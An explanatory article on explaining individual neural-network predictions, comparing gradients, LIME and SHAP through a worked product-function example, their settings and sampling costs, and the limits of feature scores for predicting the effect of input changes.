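# Training neural networks to explain their own predictions, compared with LIME and SHAP

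## What does a linear explanation of one prediction say?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, called features, into a prediction. A feature might be a loan applicant's income or debts, or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions fit a large set of examples. Anyone who has the trained network can follow every multiplication in it, but there may be billions, and reading them would not help a refused applicant see what counted against her. Researchers therefore look for a much shorter explanation of a single prediction, usually one number per feature.

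The law creates some of the demand for such explanations. Lenders in the United States who turn down an application must state their principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure, proposed by a US bank, that picks those reasons by scoring the features. Doctors can use the scores to judge how much to trust a prediction. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out that a prediction of "healthy" deserves more trust if it rests on relevant clinical information rather than an accident of the dataset.

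There are two ways to get the numbers. A post hoc explainer is a separate program that examines a trained network without changing it; LIME and SHAP are two popular ones. Alternatively, developers can design the network to produce a built-in explanation as it computes its prediction. Both approaches rely heavily on the linear model, a kind of predictor that people can understand without an explainer.

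### Why a linear model explains itself

A linear model computes a weighted sum:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, each θ is its coefficient, and θ₀ is a fixed starting value. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons why people can interpret such a model. The features are observations or measurements, and each coefficient has a sign and a size. The terms θᵢxᵢ are also added together, so a reader can consider each one separately.

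A textbook chapter, *GLM, GAM and more*, fits a model of this kind to the number of bicycles rented in a day. On a day off, one more degree of temperature adds 74.5 rentals to the prediction, and one more unit of wind speed subtracts 45.5, regardless of the humidity.

A linear explanation can be hard to understand when its features are unfamiliar or too numerous. The concrete-strength data that Samek and colleagues use include cement, water and age, which anybody understands, but also "superplasticizer", which only a specialist would understand. A single pixel means little to anyone. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite Zachary Lipton's objection that a linear model with very many features is no more interpretable than a compact neural network.

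Additivity fails in the bicycle data. An extra degree of warmth adds fewer rentals on workdays than on other days, only 40.1, presumably because commuters ride in any weather. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The chapter accounts for it by adding a column to the data that equals the temperature on workdays and zero otherwise, with a coefficient of −34.4. For two numerical features, the extra column is their product. The model is still linear in its columns, but temperature no longer has a single effect that applies to every day.

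### Coefficients for a curved function

The product of two features is about the simplest function that no plain linear model can match:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

Take the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. One can picture a rectangle 2 metres wide and 3 metres high, with the area as the prediction. With the height fixed at 3, the area is 3x₁, so it grows by 3 per unit of width. With the width fixed at 2, it grows by 2 per unit of height. The gradient is the list of these slopes at one input, here (3, 2). It supplies the coefficients of a linear explanation g of this one prediction:

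g(x₁, x₂) = 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3)

If the width changes by a and the height by b, the true output is (2 + a)(3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab, and g omits only the ab term. If both features rise by 0.1, g predicts 6.5 and the true output is 6.51. If both rise by 2, g predicts 16 and the true output is 20.

A linear explanation of a curved function needs to state its neighbourhood, the set or distribution of nearby inputs over which it is supposed to hold. A function is locally linear in that neighbourhood if one fixed set of coefficients describes it well throughout. For example, the product of two inputs is, for most purposes, locally linear within a tenth of a unit of (2, 3), but it is not locally linear within two units.

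On a deep network, the gradient can be a poor choice for the coefficients. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to the image classifier VGG-16 and found that the gradient of its "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. One can instead fit a plane to the network's outputs across the whole neighbourhood. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, stress that a gradient depends only on the function and the point, while a fitted plane also depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. For the product, the two methods give the same coefficients whenever the changes a and b are independent and average zero, but on a jagged function they can give very different ones.

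### Contribution and coefficient

People ask how much of a particular output is due to a feature, and how the output would change if the feature changed. In a linear model, both answers come from the same coefficients, so it is easy to miss that the answers differ.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The second investment has the larger coefficient, so the next dollar should go into it. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher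 by contribution, which in a linear model is the coefficient times the feature value.

The units also differ, with coefficients in rentals per degree and contributions in rentals. The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients "local" and the contributions "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the two terms, and *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), on neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes "sensitivity" from "attribution".

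Contributions also depend on a baseline, the reference input or data distribution that represents a feature being absent. The investment example uses zero. With a baseline value for each feature, the contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. *Automated Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Footballing Actions in Words* (2025) uses the average over the dataset, so the contributions to a shot's estimated chance of scoring reflect what was unusual about that shot. Changing the baseline can greatly change the contributions, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. If the typical investor also puts $100,000 into the first investment, using that amount as the baseline makes the investment's contribution zero.

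The shared arithmetic stops working for a curved function. Multiplying each slope of the product at (2, 3) by its feature value and adding the results gives 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12, twice the actual output of 6. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that gradient times input estimates the difference between f(x) and f(0) by extending the slopes at x back to zero. Here that means a step of a = −2 and b = −3, which is much too large for the slopes to stay accurate, and the estimate is 6 too high because it leaves out the term ab.

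Taking the slopes at the baseline doesn't work either, because both are zero at (0, 0) and the contributions would sum to zero. Halfway between the baseline and the input, at (1, 1.5), the slopes are 1.5 and 1, which gives contributions of 1.5 · 2 = 3 and 1 · 3 = 3, and these sum to 6. Integrated Gradients generalises this by averaging the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. For the product, the average equals the halfway value. The contributions (3, 3) account for the output, while the coefficients (3, 2) predict the effect of a small change. Dividing each contribution by its feature value gives 1.5 and 1, half the true slopes, so it doesn't recover the coefficients.

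The even split depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0), only x₂ changes on the way to (2, 3), so x₂ receives all 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the same function at (1, 1) and concludes that both answers are valid, each relative to its own baseline.

The difference between a contribution and a coefficient matters especially to credit applicants, because they want to know what to change. In an experiment in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 32.3% of SHAP explanations highlighted the share of available credit that a person was using. Changing that feature alone could have won approval in only 10.7% of those cases. A coefficient suits the applicant's question better, but it too describes the model rather than the world. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading feature scores as causal effects without further assumptions. If editing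 the income field raises the model's score by 3, earning more would not necessarily raise it by 3, because a new job may change other features at the same time.

### Four measures of an explanation

Researchers grade explanations on several properties, and the product is simple enough to compute each by hand.

Fidelity is how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs in the neighbourhood. Plumb and colleagues measure it as the average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ drawn from the neighbourhood, so lower is better. If the neighbourhood is the four points at which each feature is 1 above or below its value in (2, 3), the error of g is ab, which is always 1 or −1, and the average squared error is 1. With steps of 0.1 the average falls to 0.0001, so a fidelity figure means very little unless the neighbourhood is reported with it.

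Stability is how little the explanation changes between similar inputs. A common measure is the squared distance between the two lists of scores, where lower is again better. At (2.1, 3.1) the gradient of the product is (3.1, 2.1), so its squared distance from (3, 2) is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A linear model scores zero. An explainer that returns the same list for every input also scores zero, so stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Stability can also conflict with usefulness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no scoring method can both vary continuously with the input and reliably guide people to changes that help them.

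Completeness is the property that contributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. For the product with baseline (0, 0), the contributions (3, 3) satisfy completeness, since 3 + 3 = 6 − 0. Gradient times input does not, because its contributions add up to 12. Completeness constrains only the total, not how it is divided between the inputs, so (100, −94) would also satisfy it.

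Faithfulness is the hardest to define. The scores should reflect what the model relies on, and the usual test is to remove features and measure the change in output. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the product from 6 to 0, so an explanation that gave x₁ no importance would be unfaithful. An explanation that names x₁ as the only important feature does well on one common test and badly on another. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after deleting the named features. A large drop is good, and here it is 6, the entire output. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other features. A small drop is good, but here it is also 6, because f(2, 0) = 0. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third based on squared error, can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also note that some papers use "fidelity" or "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness.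 The product is a good reason to keep these terms separate, because its gradient has excellent fidelity close to (2, 3), but multiplying that gradient by the input gives scores that add up to 12, twice what completeness requires.

Some of this conflict is unavoidable. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 6, and so does removing x₂ or removing both. No two scores can add up to match all three drops. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the contribution methods they compared, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods agree. They found such a case in a shallow network for judging the sentiment of film reviews, where each word acted almost independently of its context.

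### Explaining afterwards or training for it

If explanations are easy for linear models and awkward for curved ones, developers can try to influence how curved the network is. Their tool is a penalty, a term added to the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

total loss = prediction error + λ · penalty

The weight λ sets how much the penalty for being far from locally linear counts relative to prediction error. Suppose one version of a network has a prediction error of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.50, while another has 0.33 and 0.10. Training minimises the error plus λ times the penalty. With λ = 0, the first version has the lower total. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.35 and 0.34, so the slightly less accurate version has the lower total.

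Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use such a penalty in a built-in design, where the network computes new coefficients for each input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts built-in designs into five families, some of which explain predictions with rules or typical examples and so have no coefficients to compare with LIME's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes training a built-in design with 8 billion parameters that traces its output to words in the input and to human-readable concepts.

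A post hoc explainer works on an existing network, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that it may be the only option in that case. But Plumb and colleagues complain that its users usually have no remedy if the explanations are poor, and that built-in designs restrict the choice of model and may reduce accuracy. Their method combines the two approaches. It leaves the architecture unchanged and keeps LIME as the explainer, but adds a penalty during training so that the finished network is easier for LIME to fit.

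## What do LIME and SHAP compute?

LIME and SHAP need no access to a model's internals. Both feed the model altered copies of one input, record the outputs, and fit a linear model to them. The results depend on how they alter and weight the copies, so the same prediction can receive quite different scores.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME first converts the input into a representation that a person can understand, which may differ from the features the model uses. This interpretable representation is a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for each component of the input. In a text, the components are words, and changing a one to a zero deletes a word. In an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and changing a one to a zero turns a patch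 grey.

LIME then picks at random how many components to keep and which ones, builds the altered copy, and runs the model on it. It repeats this many times, often thousands. Each copy z receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

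Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros. The sum is the squared error that measures fidelity, with near copies counting for more. Ω(g) is a charge for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit: Ω is zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite if it has more. Trying every set of K components would take too long, so LIME picks the set with the lasso, a form of regression that drives many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits those K by least squares.

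A shorter explanation fits less well. For the rectangle with sides (2, 3) and steps of 0.1, the full linear explanation had an average squared error of 0.0001. With K = 1, LIME would keep only the width, which has the steeper slope, and the error would rise to 0.0401.

Even a short list can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But the choice of components limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as retro, switching patches off can't reveal the rule, because no single patch is responsible.

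### Numerical features

A feature such as income has no obvious "off" position. One option is to make copies of the input, add a little random noise to every feature, and fit a plane to the network's outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues study this version in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). They draw the copies from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the input, so most copies lie close to it and need no distance weights. They prove that with unlimited samples the plane's coefficients equal the average gradient across the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients at noisy copies of the input, converges to the same values.

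The product x₁x₂ has slopes (x₂, x₁) at any point (x₁, x₂), and their average around (2, 3) is (3, 2). LIME with independent noise therefore returns coefficients near (3, 2).

A real run uses a limited number of copies, so the ab term, which the plane leaves out, adds random error to the coefficients. If the noise has standard deviation s and LIME draws n copies, each coefficient has a standard error of about s · √(3/n). With s = 0.1 and n = 100 that is 0.017, so repeated runs might put the first coefficient at 2.98 or 3.01. With s = 2 and the same n, it is 0.35. SmoothGrad's standard error on this function is s/√n, so LIME needs three times as many copies to match it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad converged faster in their experiments. LIME's advantage is that it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

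By default, the LIME package instead cuts each numerical feature into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data, according to its documentation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this default. For every copy, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it, so the copies come from the whole range of the data. A feature's component is one if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the input's and zero if it doesn't.

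Suppose the widths and heights in the training data are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 5. The width of 2 falls in the bin from 1.25 to 2.5, and the height of 3 in the bin from 2.5 to 3.75. LIME's coefficient for width is then the weighted average output for widths inside the bin minus the weighted average for widths outside it. Widths average 1.875 inside the bin and 2.71 outside it, so the coefficient is negative, at about −2. The coefficient for height is about +2. The −2 reflects that 2 is a small width for this data, and a user who mistook it for a slope would wrongly conclude that making the rectangle narrower increases its area.

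Garreau and von Luxburg prove that all inputs in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The rectangle (1.3, 3.7) would thus get the same coefficients as (2, 3), although its slopes are (3.7, 1.3). When they explained a linear model with ten features, increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all the coefficients close to zero. The input lay near the middle of the data, and with five bins the average of the middle bin equals the average of the others. In a model trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the kernel width.

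A LIME user therefore has to choose the components, the kernel width, the number of copies and the number of features to report. For tables with d features, the package's defaults are a width of 0.75 · √d, 5,000 copies and ten reported features. For images, the defaults are a width of 0.25 and 1,000 copies. Researchers often use other values. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 copies. By the formula above, a copy at distance 0.5 would then have a weight of exp(−25), which is practically zero. There is no agreed way to pick the width. It should be small where the model curves sharply, but *Green LIME* (2025) points out that users often don't know where that is. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, which can make explanations inconsistent.

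### How SHAP divides the output

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the d features. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The contribution of feature i is

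φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i. The contribution is therefore the average change in output when i arrives.

For the product with reference (0, 0), v is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding the width first leaves v at 0, and adding the height then raises it to 6. In the opposite order, the width adds the 6. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 3, so SHAP returns (3, 3), the same as Integrated Gradients.

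The value of v(S) depends on what replaces an absent feature in the model's input. One option is a single reference value, such as zero. Another is to insert values from a background dataset, whether or not they fit the features that are present, and average the outputs. This is called averaging over the marginal distribution. Averaging over the conditional distribution uses only values that occur together with the present features.

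The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can determine whether a feature gets any credit. For example, suppose a model outputs the width and ignores the height, in data where the height is always 1.5 times the width and the average width is 1. For the input (2, 3), the marginal version credits the width with 2 − 1 = 1 and the height with 0. Under the conditional version, a height of 3 implies a width of 2, so knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 1 to 2, and each feature gets 0.5.

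Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional distribution, but simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent, which makes the conditional distribution the same as the marginal one. The SHAP package also fills in values from a background dataset. In a linear model with independent features, this gives the familiar contributions, with the average as the baseline. If the evenly spread rectangles serve as the background for the product, the average output is 6.25, and the contributions at (2, 3) are −1.375 for the width and 1.125 for the height. They add up to 6 − 6.25 = −0.25. The width's contribution is negative for the same reason as in LIME's default explanation.

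Lundberg and Lee prove that once v is fixed, only one set of additive scores satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness means that a component already absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, the feature's score doesn't fall. The theorem doesn't specify how to define v, so it is compatible with both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) as scores in the width example.

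### From subsets to a regression

The exact formula uses the value of v for every subset of features. With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Galinkin notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) that the exact computation is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no fast exact method works for every model.

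Some kinds of model have shortcuts. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, and TreeSHAP uses this structure to compute exact values quickly, even for large collections of trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a complete proof for the version that uses the marginal distribution, which is the SHAP package's default when the user supplies background data. Another version, the default in the separate package shapiq, estimates absent features from the number of training examples that followed each path through the tree. The two packages can therefore give different exact values for the same tree.

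For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which is essentially LIME with different weights. The product example shows why the weights matter. When LIME keeps each feature on or sets it to zero, the output is 6 with both features on and 0 in the other three cases. If a copy has weight 1 with both features on, ½ with one on and ¼ with neither on, the weighted fit has a coefficient of 4 for each feature and an intercept of −2.67. It predicts 5.33 for the input itself instead of the true output of 6, so it breaks local accuracy. A wider kernel lowers the coefficients towards 3, and a narrower one raises them towards 6.

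KernelSHAP removes the sparsity term and replaces LIME's adjustable kernel with a fixed one:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where "d choose |S|" is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set. In practice, as Sarpong and Commey explain, KernelSHAP treats those two as strict conditions. The intercept must equal the baseline output, and the contributions must add up to the difference between the output and that baseline. For the product, this means an intercept of 0 and contributions that sum to 6. The two remaining subsets both have an output of 0 and equal weights, so the regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂² and splits the 6 evenly into (3, 3).

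Lundberg and Lee explain that a regression can compute the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, because the value is a difference between averages and an average is the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers. With the right weights, the regression returns exactly that difference. SHAP users don't have to choose a kernel width, but they still have to choose the background data and the number of subsets to test.

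### Why (3, 2) and (3, 3) are both right

With these settings, LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns contributions. Each pair of scores is correct for what it measures, and mistakes arise only when a user reads one kind as the other. Reading SHAP's 3 for the height as a slope would overstate the effect of a small increase by half. LIME's scores can't be read as contributions to the area, because they add up to 5 and the area is 6.

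The difference comes from the way each program alters the input, and LIME can also produce something like a contribution. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) works out what LIME returns for a linear text classifier when it switches words on and off. Each score is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient multiplied by its feature value, so it is proportional to the contribution. The choice of settings can therefore matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP:

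| Explainer and settings | Width | Height | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, small independent noise | 3 | 2 | Change in area per metre |
| LIME, default bins, data from 0 to 5 | about −2 | about 2 | Average area inside the input's bin minus average area outside it |
| LIME, features on or set to zero | 4 | 4 | Weighted effect of switching a side on |
| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | Share of 6 − 0 |
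| SHAP, background data from 0 to 5 | −1.375 | 1.125 | Share of 6 − 6.25 |

### Sampling noise and cost

Both methods spend most of their time running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a deep image classifier, took about 10 minutes. For a model with d features, KernelSHAP tests 2d + 2,048 subsets by default, or 2,108 for thirty features. It averages predictions over the background data for each subset, so a background of 100 rows requires 210,800 predictions. For ten features, the default covers every subset.

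Both programs usually return slightly different numbers on each run. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on the same inputs, the ranking of the coefficients varied. They prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but for ten features and four bins the proof requires more than 10¹⁶ copies. In practice, 5,000 were enough for the average coefficients to match the theory on linear models with 10 and 20 features. Repeating the run measures the sampling noise, but explanations can also vary because of small changes to the input or the model. Knab, Marton and colleagues observe in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) that people who see this instability can't tell what causes it.

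Choosing the copies more carefully reduces the noise. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to reduce the number of model runs needed. For the product, testing only the four points where each side is 0.1 above or below its value gives exactly (3, 2), because the ab terms cancel, while 100 random copies leave a standard error of 0.017.

KernelSHAP benefits from the same idea through paired sampling, which always tests a subset together with its complement. If KernelSHAP tested only the subset that contains the width, it would find an output of 0 and assign all 6 to the height. Testing only the height would give the reverse, and testing both assigns 3 to each. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling improves KernelSHAP's estimates, and in its example 256 samples were enough for very accurate results on average. According to *Adalina* (2026), pairing reduces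 the error of a related family of estimators only under certain conditions.

Recent work also changes how often each subset size is drawn. With ten features, 39% of the draws in the original scheme are subsets of one or nine features. According to *RelShap* (2026), Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) draws every size equally often, so those two sizes get 22%. *Adalina* derives a compromise that gives them 30%. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), Leverage SHAP's scheme guarantees that the number of subsets needed for a given accuracy grows only a little faster than the number of terms in the regression. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), Aanes proposes drawing subsets without replacement. The program then never tests the same subset twice, and it can estimate the sampling error in each score.

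The kernelshap package for R now computes exact values by default for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with paired sampling above that. Since version 0.47.0, the Python package SHAP has kept only ten features by default when it runs KernelSHAP. In a model with thirty features, at least twenty therefore get a score of zero, and the scores of the others include their contributions because the total must stay the same. A user who wants every feature scored has to change the setting. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 added a log message for when the package uses only a sample of the background data.

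Other researchers replace the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples from a small ball around the input and fits a curve made of straight pieces. On diabetes and wine data, at LIME's default width, its errors were lower and varied less than LIME's for three kinds of classifier. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped model instead. *PolySHAP* adds products of features to KernelSHAP's regression. For the rectangle, a single term, 6 times the product of the two on/off values, would fit all four outputs exactly. These models capture more of the curvature, but the reader no longer gets just one coefficient per feature.

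A trained network can also explain predictions without a new round of sampling for each one. In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues train one neural network on the outputs of an existing model, which stays unchanged. Their network produces a separate set of linear weights for each new input, and they combine these weights with a single simple model to get a score for every feature. This moves computation from each explanation to a single round of training.

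## Can LIME and SHAP scores predict what happens when an input changes?

Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x, and the data are symmetric about zero. At x = 0 the output equals the average output, so the SHAP value is 0, yet any change in x changes the output by the same amount. At x = −2 the SHAP value is −2, although raising x would raise the output. Reading the sign of the SHAP value as the direction of the effect would give the wrong answer for every negative input, which is half the data.

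A large score can be just as misleading. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, gets a SHAP value of 2. The slope at x = 1 is 0 and the output is already at its maximum, so a higher x would lower it, although she might conclude from her score that a higher x would raise it.

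With one feature, completeness means the SHAP value must equal f(x) minus the average output. The average depends on other people's data, so the score can change while the model and the person stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) has an example with the model x₁ − x₂² and a person at (16, 4). If x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the population, its average square is 13, and the second feature's SHAP value is 13 − 16 = −3. If the spread is from 2 to 8, the average square is 28 and the SHAP value is +12, although the model's slope in x₂ at that point is −8 in both cases.

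### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no way of interpreting SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can guarantee better results than guessing when predicting the direction of the effect of an input change.

The theorem models the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a credit score, and answers it by applying a rule to the feature scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no. Both are worst-case figures, so they have to hold for every model in the class under consideration. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the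 time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1 for this kind of guessing, and under the theorem's conditions no rule can guarantee a higher total.

Two of the conditions concern the explainer. It must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline data. It must also be linear, which lets one score the parts of a sum separately. For example, if a model adds a function of income to a function of debt, the income score depends only on the income function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

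The class of models must also be rich enough that behaviour near one input doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. If a model from the class is kept unchanged near the input and continued with linear pieces further out, the result must still belong to the class. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. Finally, some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

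The proof builds pairs of models that have the same scores but respond differently when the input changes. Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is the single value 0, so that SHAP returns f(1) − f(0). Model A is f(x) = x, so its output at 1, its SHAP value and its slope are all 1. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then equals 2 − x for every higher x. Its output at 1 and its SHAP value are also 1, but its slope at 1 is −1. A user who sees an output of 1 and a score of 1 therefore can't know whether raising x raises or lowers the output.

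The outer piece could have ended at a different height, which would have changed the score. If the baseline is a whole dataset, we can tilt the outer pieces until the average output is right. With many features, we can build one such function for each feature and add them up. Linearity lets us score each function separately, and completeness determines each score, so any local behaviour can occur with any list of scores. Two models can therefore have the same scores but behave differently near the input, and a rule based on the scores must treat them alike. If the rule answers yes to both with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

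The theorem covers several practical uses of feature scores, including recourse (finding a change that would get a person a better decision) and checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray.

### Experiments and a direct alternative

The theorem doesn't show how often this problem occurs in ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well one can answer such questions about trained networks from feature scores. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot a rule's sensitivity against its false alarm rate. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the straight diagonal that random guessing gives.

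An alternative to using LIME or SHAP scores is to run the model on the changed inputs. If a loan applicant wants to know whether another $5,000 of income would win approval, the bank can enter the higher figure and check the decision. For a question about a range of changes, the user can draw changes at random from that range, run the model on each and count the results. With 10,000 runs, the estimated share of changes that lead to a given decision has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. By comparison, KernelSHAP needs 102,400 predictions to test every subset of ten features against 100 background rows. However, the direct method requires the user to state the question first, and the answer to one question may be no use for another.

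### How far the result reaches

SHAP may do better on a given network, such as a bank's credit model, than the worst case allows, because nobody chose that network to defeat SHAP. But SHAP can mislead even for f(x) = x, where half of the inputs get a negative SHAP value although the slope is positive. People can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

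The theorem doesn't apply to a linear model with independent features. Kumar and colleagues derive that the SHAP value is then the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so a user who knows the average can divide the SHAP value by that distance to recover the coefficient. In the bicycle model from the first section, temperature contributes 149 rentals on a day off that is 2 degrees warmer than average, and 149 / 2 = 74.5 rentals per degree. The division fails only when the temperature is exactly average, because the contribution is then zero whatever the coefficient is.

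Additive models, which are sums of one-feature curves, fall in between. Model B is additive because it has only one feature. Its single score was misleading, but a plot of its SHAP values at many inputs would trace the whole curve, including the downward slope near 1. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that such plots match the model's behaviour if and only if the model is additive. In any other model, some feature's SHAP value also depends on the other features.

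When Günther and colleagues increased a patient's age in a model that predicts heart disease and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A doctor looking at the SHAP values would expect it to rise, because in a plot of this patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age. The plot shows only the contribution of age, but changing age can also change the contributions of other features. For example, chest pain during exercise might count as risky only above a certain age.

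Günther and colleagues propose publishing the plot together with the results of new model runs. For every patient in the region, the provider varies the age, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the plot. The doctor can use the plot to forecast how the prediction would change, within the envelope's margin, only if the envelope is narrow. Günther and colleagues also prove a bound that helps in choosing the region. If the variance of each SHAP value among patients with the same value of its feature averages less than ε, then an additive model fits the network in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. SHAP plots can therefore help answer some questions about input changes, but the justification for the forecast comes from the extra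 model runs.

### Sharing credit for an output

SHAP's defenders can reply that it isn't meant to predict what happens when an input changes. Shapley values divide the difference between two outputs among the input features. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make this comparison explicit by having the user pick one or more reference inputs. SHAP then explains why the model's output differs from its output for those references. If an applicant scores 40 and a successful applicant scores 70, the contributions might be −20 for debts and −10 for income. Together they account for the whole 30-point gap, but paying off the debts wouldn't necessarily raise the applicant's score by 20 points.

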